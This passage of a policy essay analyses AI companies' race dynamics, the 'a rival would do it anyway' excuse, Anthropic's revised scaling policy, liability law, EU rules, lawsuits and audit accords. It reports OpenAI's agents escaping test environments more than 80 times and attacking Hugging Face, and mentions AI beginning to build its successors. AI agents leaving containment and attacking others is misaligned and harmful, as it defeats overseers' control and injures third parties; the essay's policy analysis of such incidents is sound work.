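Young also kept ordinary blame for people who are at fault, so Alder would still answer for the skipped tests. In a foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people can also be blamed for neglecting forward-looking duties. If someone had a duty last year to help change a system and did nothing, she is to blame for that now. This seems right, and it means that "we all share the responsibility" stops being an excuse for anyone who has had time to act on that responsibility and hasn't.

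### What do people do when someone else would do it anyway?

Economists have tested whether people act on this excuse, though not whether it is a good one. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants in Germany money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died if the researchers hadn't stepped in. Of the people who decided alone, 45.9% took €10 and let the mouse die. In another group, a seller with a mouse in their care could bargain with one buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal. In this group, 72.2% of sellers agreed to a price of €10 or less. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 75.9% did.

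This experiment, often cited as proof that markets corrupt, is a poor test of the replacement excuse. A seller who refused every offer saved a mouse that no other seller could kill. Bargaining with a single buyer produced most of the increase, and adding competitors made little difference. A later study, *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir, attributed the effect to repetition rather than to the market. Falk and Szech's traders had faced the choice many times, while the people deciding alone had faced it once.

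Falk and Szech, with Thomas Neuber, tested something closer to the replacement excuse in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They put people in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. Significantly more people took the money than when each person decided about a single mouse, mainly because of what they believed the others would do. Their reasoning made some sense. If each of the other seven refuses with a probability of 54%, the rate among people deciding alone in the 2013 experiment, all seven will refuse only about 1.4% of the time. Refusing then saves about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for someone deciding alone.

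Bartling and Özdemir studied this excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017). They compared people whose refusal of a selfish deal ended it with people whose refusal meant another participant could take it. People were more likely to take the deal if someone else could take it instead, but only when there was no clear social norm marking the action as immoral.

That is encouraging, but norms can also change under pressure. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman let participants trade several units each, so if one person held back, others could trade in their place. Moral restraint disappeared, and participants' views of what was acceptable also changed.

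The students faced small stakes for an hour or so, and a chief executive with investors and a board is in a different position. Still, the results suggest that the excuse should be most tempting where there is no settled norm. Few people in the drug industry would openly defend hiding deaths from the regulator on the grounds that a competitor would have done it, because there is a strong norm against hiding them. AI companies have no equally settled norm about how much testing is enough. A company that writes the excuse into its public policy may help to make it respectable.

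### Anthropic's promise to pause

The fullest written version of the argument is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first edition, from September 2023, set out *AI Safety Levels*, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included that promise.

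Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has always allowed exceptions. The 2023 edition let the company loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was likely. By 2025, Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, as long as it also acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

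On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it won't promise to do alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition, attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the most careless developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and to influence anyone. This reasoning includes both the replacement and influence arguments. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

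When it announced the change, Anthropic gave three other reasons, and it's useful to separate them because rivals aren't behind all of them:

- *Ambiguous tests.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory trials finished only after newer models had come out.
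- *Slow governments.* Politicians had turned towards competitiveness, and federal action on safety hadn't arrived.
- *Impossible safeguards.* The higher levels might require security that no company can achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which says that protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

The tests would be just as ambiguous if Anthropic had no competitors, and at least some of the security problem would remain. If nobody can yet protect a model from the most capable states, a promise to pause until someone can means stopping, perhaps for years. A company with no rivals could keep that promise and accept the delay. So the race is Anthropic's reason for not stopping, but it isn't why the original promise would have required it to stop.

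Defenders of the change can say that a modest promise a company will keep is better than one nobody expects it to keep. Anthropic also changed the text openly, before it reached the levels where the old promise would have hurt it most, and it reports that it met the third safety level on its own at reasonable cost. Critics can answer that the old promise was meant to bind the company when keeping it began to hurt the company, and that dropping it shortly before then showed that Anthropic had been free to drop it.

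### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept some promises in Appendix A of the policy, each of which applies only if the company has a certain kind of evidence about its competitors.

| Situation | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What it then promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
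| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

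A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

The table leaves out the most important case. Suppose Anthropic has two close competitors and one of them is careless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't far enough ahead to meet the condition in the first row, and not every competitor is careful, as the second row requires. When competitors are close, one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay, and having more rivals makes that more likely. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are is only 41%.

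The burden of proof also favours the company. Anthropic has not promised to delay when it doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it says will often be the case. It could instead have promised to delay unless it had strong evidence that a competitor was being careless, so that uncertainty would lead to caution.

Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and it makes the replacement excuse harder to use quietly. If it decides that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because others would do so anyway, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to bring about regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, it must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. Such a record would help investigators,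 who had to search for one at Ford, Merck and Meta.

These clauses are no longer hypothetical. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models, and a document from the day before says that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hasn't crossed the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

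Neither promise to delay is likely to apply now. Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to build its own successors across the industry, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor is close. It is also unlikely to have strong evidence that every close competitor has contained the risk, since his main example of danger was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Such evidence may never be easy to get, because the race gives each company a reason to hide it. METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival with its own version of Appendix A would have trouble establishing from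 the published report that Anthropic was careful. Meta's settlement with the states also includes a promise that depends on rivals, but anyone can check whether YouTube and TikTok have met its conditions.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. The company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If OpenAI doesn't know what its rivals are doing, its ordinary rules stay in force.

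The last condition also limits a race to the bottom. Suppose the rules call for safeguards of strength 10 and a rival launches at 4. OpenAI could go down to 5 or so, but no further. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't cite OpenAI as a reason to go lower, because it would already be below OpenAI. But OpenAI judges all this itself, and comparing two companies' safeguards is much harder than comparing two numbers.

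Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 describes some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers used them. It says Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar safeguards. The passage sets no standard of evidence and no minimum below which Google won't go. On paper, OpenAI has the strictest clause about rivals of the three, and Anthropic has the most elaborate. But a strict clause about releases does not make an unmonitored hacking test safer, as the failures of 2026 showed.

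### Who was free to slow down?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies used this argument to ask the US government for help. The statement they signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow everyone down at once.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. The other two proposals required coordination, and he thought some of it would be legally difficult without the government's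 support.

After Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk also supported the call (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, by Berkowitz's count (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Cheng (2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*) considered the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

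David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March and by then chair of the President's council on science and technology, answered that these companies *are* the frontier, so if they don't want to build superintelligence they can agree not to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told them to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to rely on product liability instead of an approval process. Bolt (2026) wrote in the conservative outlet Townhall, in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, that this exposed a bluff. Critics on the other side of politics were suspicious too, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

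In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think the company in front should decide how fast everyone goes.

The disagreement between Sacks and Amodei is partly about which game the companies are playing. In the stag hunt version of the Alder and Birch game, Alder should be careful if it thinks Birch is more than 75% likely to be careful. If the companies are in a game like this, Sacks could be right that they need only confidence in each other, not permission, and four public endorsements in nine hours should have increased that confidence. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even complete confidence is not enough, and they need something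 that binds them.

To make his case, Amodei has to show that a company which slowed down alone would mostly hand its place to others, and that the companies couldn't reassure each other lawfully, for example through separate announcements confirmed by outside evaluators. He also has to show that Anthropic had already used the freedom it had to slow down. This last point is awkward for him because, in early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before. The finding doesn't prove that he was insincere, since his essay was less than two months old and he had never proposed to halt progress, but it is evidence that Anthropic wasn't slowing down.

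Sacks has just as much to prove. His argument works only if the four companies could stop without a fifth developer, in China or at Meta, taking their place. Liability would also have to deter them enough, although no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. And he tells the companies to agree with each other while mocking them for asking whether they legally may. They had reason to ask, since nine days after his essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported an antitrust suit over the supposed deal.

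The strength of each side's case depends on how long a slowdown they have in mind. On precautions that take days or weeks, Sacks has the stronger case, as OpenAI's pauses suggest. There is no example of a slowdown of a year or more, and Amodei's claim that nobody can do that alone is at least plausible. In his November essay, he still called a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

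In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), published in October, Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be the best one available and still not be good enough. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's own Appendix A probably didn't require this. The company had no antitrust waiver and no binding agreement with its rivals, so Sacks was right that it didn't need them to pause releases. But Anthropic can still use its best models internally during the pause. Amodei's greatest worry in September was about AI that helps to build its successor, and a company can build such AI without releasing anything.

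## Which policies follow from each account?

Anthropic chose to pause its releases, so it can also choose when to resume them. Anyone who wants caution to last longer than a company finds convenient needs a policy that changes company behaviour, such as liability, licensing, mandatory testing or permission for rivals to coordinate.

Policies that target one company at a time suit the firm-level account, while rules that apply to every company suit the structural one. Choosing the wrong kind can waste years. If any company in Alder's position would have cut the third month of testing, ruining Alder only makes room for another company that will cut it too. But if only Alder would have cut it, licensing the whole industry delays the careful companies to restrain one careless one.

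### Making a careless company pay

In the two-company game, hurrying gains Alder $30 million in expected contracts but adds a 10% chance of an accident. If an accident would cost Alder $200 million in lost business, before any lawsuits, the added risk is an expected loss of $20 million, so Alder hurries. If Alder also expected to pay injured patients more than $100 million after an accident, it would do better to wait.

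Damages deter Alder only as far as it expects to pay them. If patients win one case in four, because the others can't afford a lawyer or can't prove what caused the bleeding, damages have to exceed $400 million to have the same effect. This is one argument for punitive damages, which make up for the cases in which a company pays nothing. But if Alder is worth only $300 million, no court can collect more than that, and a one-in-four chance of losing everything isn't enough to make it wait.

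Liability also affects companies that nobody has sued. Suppose Birch's managers think they have a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $400 million, so they hurry. Then Alder loses in court, and Birch's managers raise their estimate to one in three. Their expected cost rises from $40 million to about $133 million, and waiting becomes the better choice for Birch too.

An account that blames the race can also support liability. If both companies expect to pay enough for a disaster, neither gains by hurrying, and neither has to trust the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a disaster costs firms only their own profits, but adds that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of the loss to society. Damages are the most direct way to do that.

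*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* holds that a shared catastrophe deters nobody, but it finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. In the game in which one fast company creates all the danger, the shared loss doesn't affect Alder's decision if Birch is already hurrying, but a bill that Alder must pay only if it hurried does. At a 10% chance of disaster, a bill of more than $300 million would outweigh the $30 million that Alder gains by hurrying.

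Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because nobody could collect damages after an existential one, and an enormous but survivable one would bankrupt the company before it had paid much. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for such risks earlier, when a smaller accident reaches court. If a release did $10 million of damage but also had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, Weil's approach would add at least $100 million in punitive damages for that risk. Its weak point is the probability, which a jury would have to choose from competing experts' guesses.

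Compulsory insurance would also make companies pay in advance. An insurer that has to cover the losses has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should already lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that they neglect rare catastrophes because research on preventing them takes too long to help in the race. If that's right, liability matters more for the disasters that are hardest to price than for the faults that customers notice.

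Liability fails most clearly when competitive pressure is strong and expected damages are small. Companies then treat damages as a cost of doing business, and repeated verdicts against them can look like accountability without changing launch dates.

### What the new European rules cover

European law has made producers pay for defective products since 1985, and the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the aim as a fair balance between consumers and producers. In 2024 the European Union replaced those rules with Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date.

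The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

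If Alder's patient were in Europe, he would have a strong claim under these rules. Alder couldn't defend itself by showing that two other developers had also shortened their tests, because the claim wouldn't depend on what an ordinarily careful company does. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some countries may limit this defence. It wouldn't help Alder, because the tests it cancelled would have found the fault.

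The reach of the rules is narrower than this makes it sound:

- Only individuals can claim. Hugging Face could not use the directive against OpenAI.
- The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They don't cover purely financial losses.
- An assistant already on sale stays under the old rules until the company substantially modifies it, which an update can do.
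- Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

Financial losses may be the biggest gap in liability, since companies increasingly sell agents that spend their customers' money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, whose customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. Even when it is not at fault, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

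The directive also does little about systems that a company is still testing. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue a careless AI company, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian politician Brando Benifei about the gap this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over reviving such rules. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

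Liability without fault works reasonably well under either account, because it doesn't require a court to choose between them. But it may steer companies towards the harms it doesn't cover, such as financial losses and harm to other businesses. If competition is what makes companies hurry, they will hurry most where these are the likely harms.

### California against OpenAI

Public authorities can sue when no single victim has enough at stake to do so. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the two main organisations that make up OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's security practices.

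The suit relies on two laws. One bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other covers *public nuisances*, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares, such as when a factory pollutes a river. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is asking for court orders to stop the practices, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

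That penalty could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during tests. If the court counted each as one violation by each defendant, the total would be about $400,000. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, and courts have sometimes counted every deceived customer as a violation. Under that approach, a million deceived Californian users would cost each defendant $2.5 billion.

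The court orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could require monitoring and isolated test systems for years, whatever OpenAI's rivals do. It is uncertain whether nuisance law would support such orders. California courts have used it to make former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up old houses. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it didn't think nuisance law covered the sale of lawful products. The comparison with opioids is weaker because OpenAI's agents were attacking another company, not being sold.

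OpenAI's public defence is structural. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesman says the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point about agents that escape from tests, since Anthropic and Google had the same problem. But his defence doesn't address the complaint that staff saw a warning in May and didn't pass it on, because no rival's schedule prevented them from sharing it.

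Suits like this one can also produce evidence, but slowly. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Outsiders may therefore learn little more unless a judge orders disclosure.

The state has built part of its case on the gap between the 80 incidents that OpenAI admitted to investigators and the 27 it had published. A rival that has published none might conclude that staying quiet is safer. A duty to report every serious incident would remove that advantage, but only if it applied to every company.

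Eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These suits fit the firm-level account better than California's because they concern what one company told its customers. But if the market produces flattering and overconfident chatbots, a victory over OpenAI would not change most children's chatbots unless the other companies settled on similar terms, as TikTok did after Meta.

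### Putting a name on the decision

Penalties on a company fall mostly on its shareholders, while the person who cut the tests may have left with a bonus. One remedy is to say in advance who answers for which risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, does a version of this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities:

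- *risk oversight*, or supervising how the company manages risk;
- *risk ownership*, or managing the risks that come from one's own part of the business;
- *risk support and monitoring*, or helping the owners and checking on them;
- *risk assurance*, or giving an independent judgment on whether the arrangements work.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

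At Alder, the chief executive refused the third month of testing without telling the board. If a board member had been in charge of risk oversight, keeping the refusal secret would have broken a written rule. The staff who repaired OpenAI's security problem in July didn't know how significant the May warning was. A risk owner for hacking tests would at least have been the obvious person to tell about the warning.

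The Code names roles inside a company but doesn't make anyone personally liable. In the United States, chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports since 2002, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Requiring executives to certify safety tests in the same way would make it harder for them to claim later that nobody had told them the results. It would probably also make them cautious about signing and add a lot of paperwork.

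If the market is the main cause of safety failures, making named people responsible for safety can produce scapegoats. A company could dismiss its head of risk, appoint a replacement with the same budget and launch date, and say it has fixed the problem. The policy works only if the named person can delay a launch.

Whistleblower protection has fewer drawbacks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, bars large AI developers from punishing certain staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires them to provide an anonymous reporting channel. This protection is useful under either account, because staff reports can show what one company ignored and whether staff at other companies see the same problem. It wouldn't stop a race by itself, since a regulator who learns that five companies are cutting tests still needs a rule that applies to all of them.

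### Tests that nobody may skip

The structural account supports mandatory testing before release more strongly than any other policy, because such testing removes the reward for skipping tests, as the US drug approval system does.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which came out in June 2026 before his call for a slowdown, proposed a regulatory system for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. An independent body would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

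David Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both can be right, because an industry can thrive and still release good products late. Sacks's side would do better to ask how much a delay harms the public. A month's wait for a slightly better chatbot does very little harm, but a month's wait for a model that helps to cure diseases could lead to deaths.

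Sacks's supporters also worry that a few rich companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. A post from August 2026, archived by The Code and apparently by Amodei, responds that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller rivals. It cites SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

Whether it is safe to exempt small developers depends on which developers create the risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk depends only on the most advanced firm, so a follower who catches up adds nothing to it. Under that assumption, the leader can pause while the follower races, and a regulator could safely exempt the follower. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a weak team takes more risks to compensate and sometimes wins, so an exemption for small developers would cover those most tempted to cut corners. A threshold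 based on what an AI model can do would probably handle this better than one based on revenue, although officials would have to test a model to learn whether it crossed the threshold.

If the firm-level account is right, compulsory testing makes careful companies wait because one or two others are careless. It also gives officials power over particular companies, which they may use to reward friends and punish critics. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Testing before release also comes too late for dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about releases wouldn't have prevented the attack.

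### A common rule and a single culprit

The European Union's AI Act sets common rules for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models but does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. They must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act more widely the same day.

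The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The maximum fine is therefore proportionally largest for small companies, which may be furthest behind in the race.

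These powers apply only to a particular company that the Commission has investigated. Enforcing a rule for the whole industry therefore still requires the evidence that a firm-level account depends on, such as who knew what and what they could have done. If the Commission never punishes anyone, a careful company will see its rivals break the rule without consequence, and the race will start again even with the rule in place. A company that thinks it has a 2% chance of paying a €600 million fine faces an expected cost of €12 million, which may be much less than the value of launching first.

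The Act has a gap similar to the one in an approval system. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a closed environment but ended up on the real internet, so lawyers could argue over whether the exemption applies.

Common rules also help courts. If a law requires three months of testing and Alder does two, the patient's lawyer no longer has to persuade a jury that a careful company would have done three. But passing the required tests should not be a complete defence, because a company may still have ignored a danger that they didn't cover, as Ford did with its fuel tank. A complete defence would also remove the reason to look for such dangers.

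### Audits by the same date

The American government has tried common deadlines without a law. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord in September 2026 that, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and supervision by boards. It had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out those that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then accepted:

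| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and publish a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A shared date is useful when companies are in a race. Hiring auditors and writing standards takes staff away from the next model, so a company that did it alone would fall slightly behind. If all six do it in the same month, none loses ground to the others, though companies outside the accord, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, could still gain on them.

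The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish and no penalty for missing any deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release three models before the first report. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding. That threat may be doing more than the companies' signatures to make them comply.

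The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells such audits, so she would gain from a rule that only accredited firms can do them. But the problem is real, because AI companies will be able to choose lenient auditors, as drivers chose lenient garages.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) provides good evidence for a remedy. It reports an experiment with the government of the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely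 to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI auditing is harder because nobody has agreed on what to measure, but the White House could copy the lottery and the common fund before that is settled.

If firm-level causes matter more than the race, the accord's weakness is that companies with bad habits can formally meet every deadline without changing those habits. For example, a chief executive who ignores warnings will also ignore those from a new internal team.

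### Less computing power, or fewer companies

Governments could also slow the race directly by limiting how much computing power each company uses. Gan's model supports a common limit, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in their NBER racing model that a limit helps only in a crowded market. When there are few firms, it takes away resources that can make each one safer.

Wioletta Dziuda told the University of Chicago (2026) that the answer may be for governments to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have room to pursue both safety and new capabilities. If a government only cut off the supply of chips in a market of three firms, each firm could respond by dropping its safety team first.

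A limit on computing power also leaves each company's priorities unchanged. Suppose a careful company puts 30% of its computing power into safety and a careless one puts in 5%. If a rule cuts each company from 100 units to 60, the careful one uses 18 units for safety instead of 30, and the careless one uses 3 instead of 5. The race slows, but the careless company still puts only 5% into safety. If the main concern is the difference between companies, a rule on the share of computing power that goes to safety would do more good than a limit on the total.

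Mowshowitz lists the five principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay on pacing: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, general pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. The speed limit is aimed at the most worrying use of computing power, and it would apply to work inside the company, which a rule about releases would miss. Inspectors would need to see that work, so the speed limit depends heavily on the principle about evaluators.

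Reducing the number of companies is a blunter method, though mergers make the race safer in the NBER model. Under the firm-level account, the effect is mixed. If each company has an independent one-in-four chance of being careless, a market of four has a 68% chance of containing at least one careless company, compared with 25% for a market of one. Fewer companies are therefore better if a single careless company is enough to cause a disaster. But if the only company left is careless, customers have no better alternative, and investigators have no other company to compare it with.

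A public developer could make the race safer without shutting down any company. In the NBER model, a government project that puts safety ahead of speed gives private companies a reason to be more cautious, and the University of Chicago notes that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. A government's promise to go slowly may also be more believable than a company's, because the government doesn't need the profits. However, a government that cared mainly about beating another country would add a better-funded competitor to the race.

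Governments could instead spend the money on safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms are more likely to hold back when safety research advances faster. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances nearly as fast as the firms can move.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies that blame the race often say they would slow down together if the law allowed it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the standard example, but rivals can also hurt customers by agreeing to sell less or to stop improving their products. A safety motive doesn't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing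 that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress can make that exception.

AI developers would make almost exactly this argument. The structural account may correctly explain rushed releases, but the Court has already rejected a very similar argument as a defence for an agreement between rivals.

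The rule exists for a good reason. In the two-company game, Alder and Birch would each earn 50 instead of 10 if they agreed to finish their tests. They would also both earn more if they agreed to double their prices, so an agreement that helps the companies may or may not help patients. German carmakers also coordinated a slowdown when they agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required, and it made the air dirtier.

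In his September essay, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

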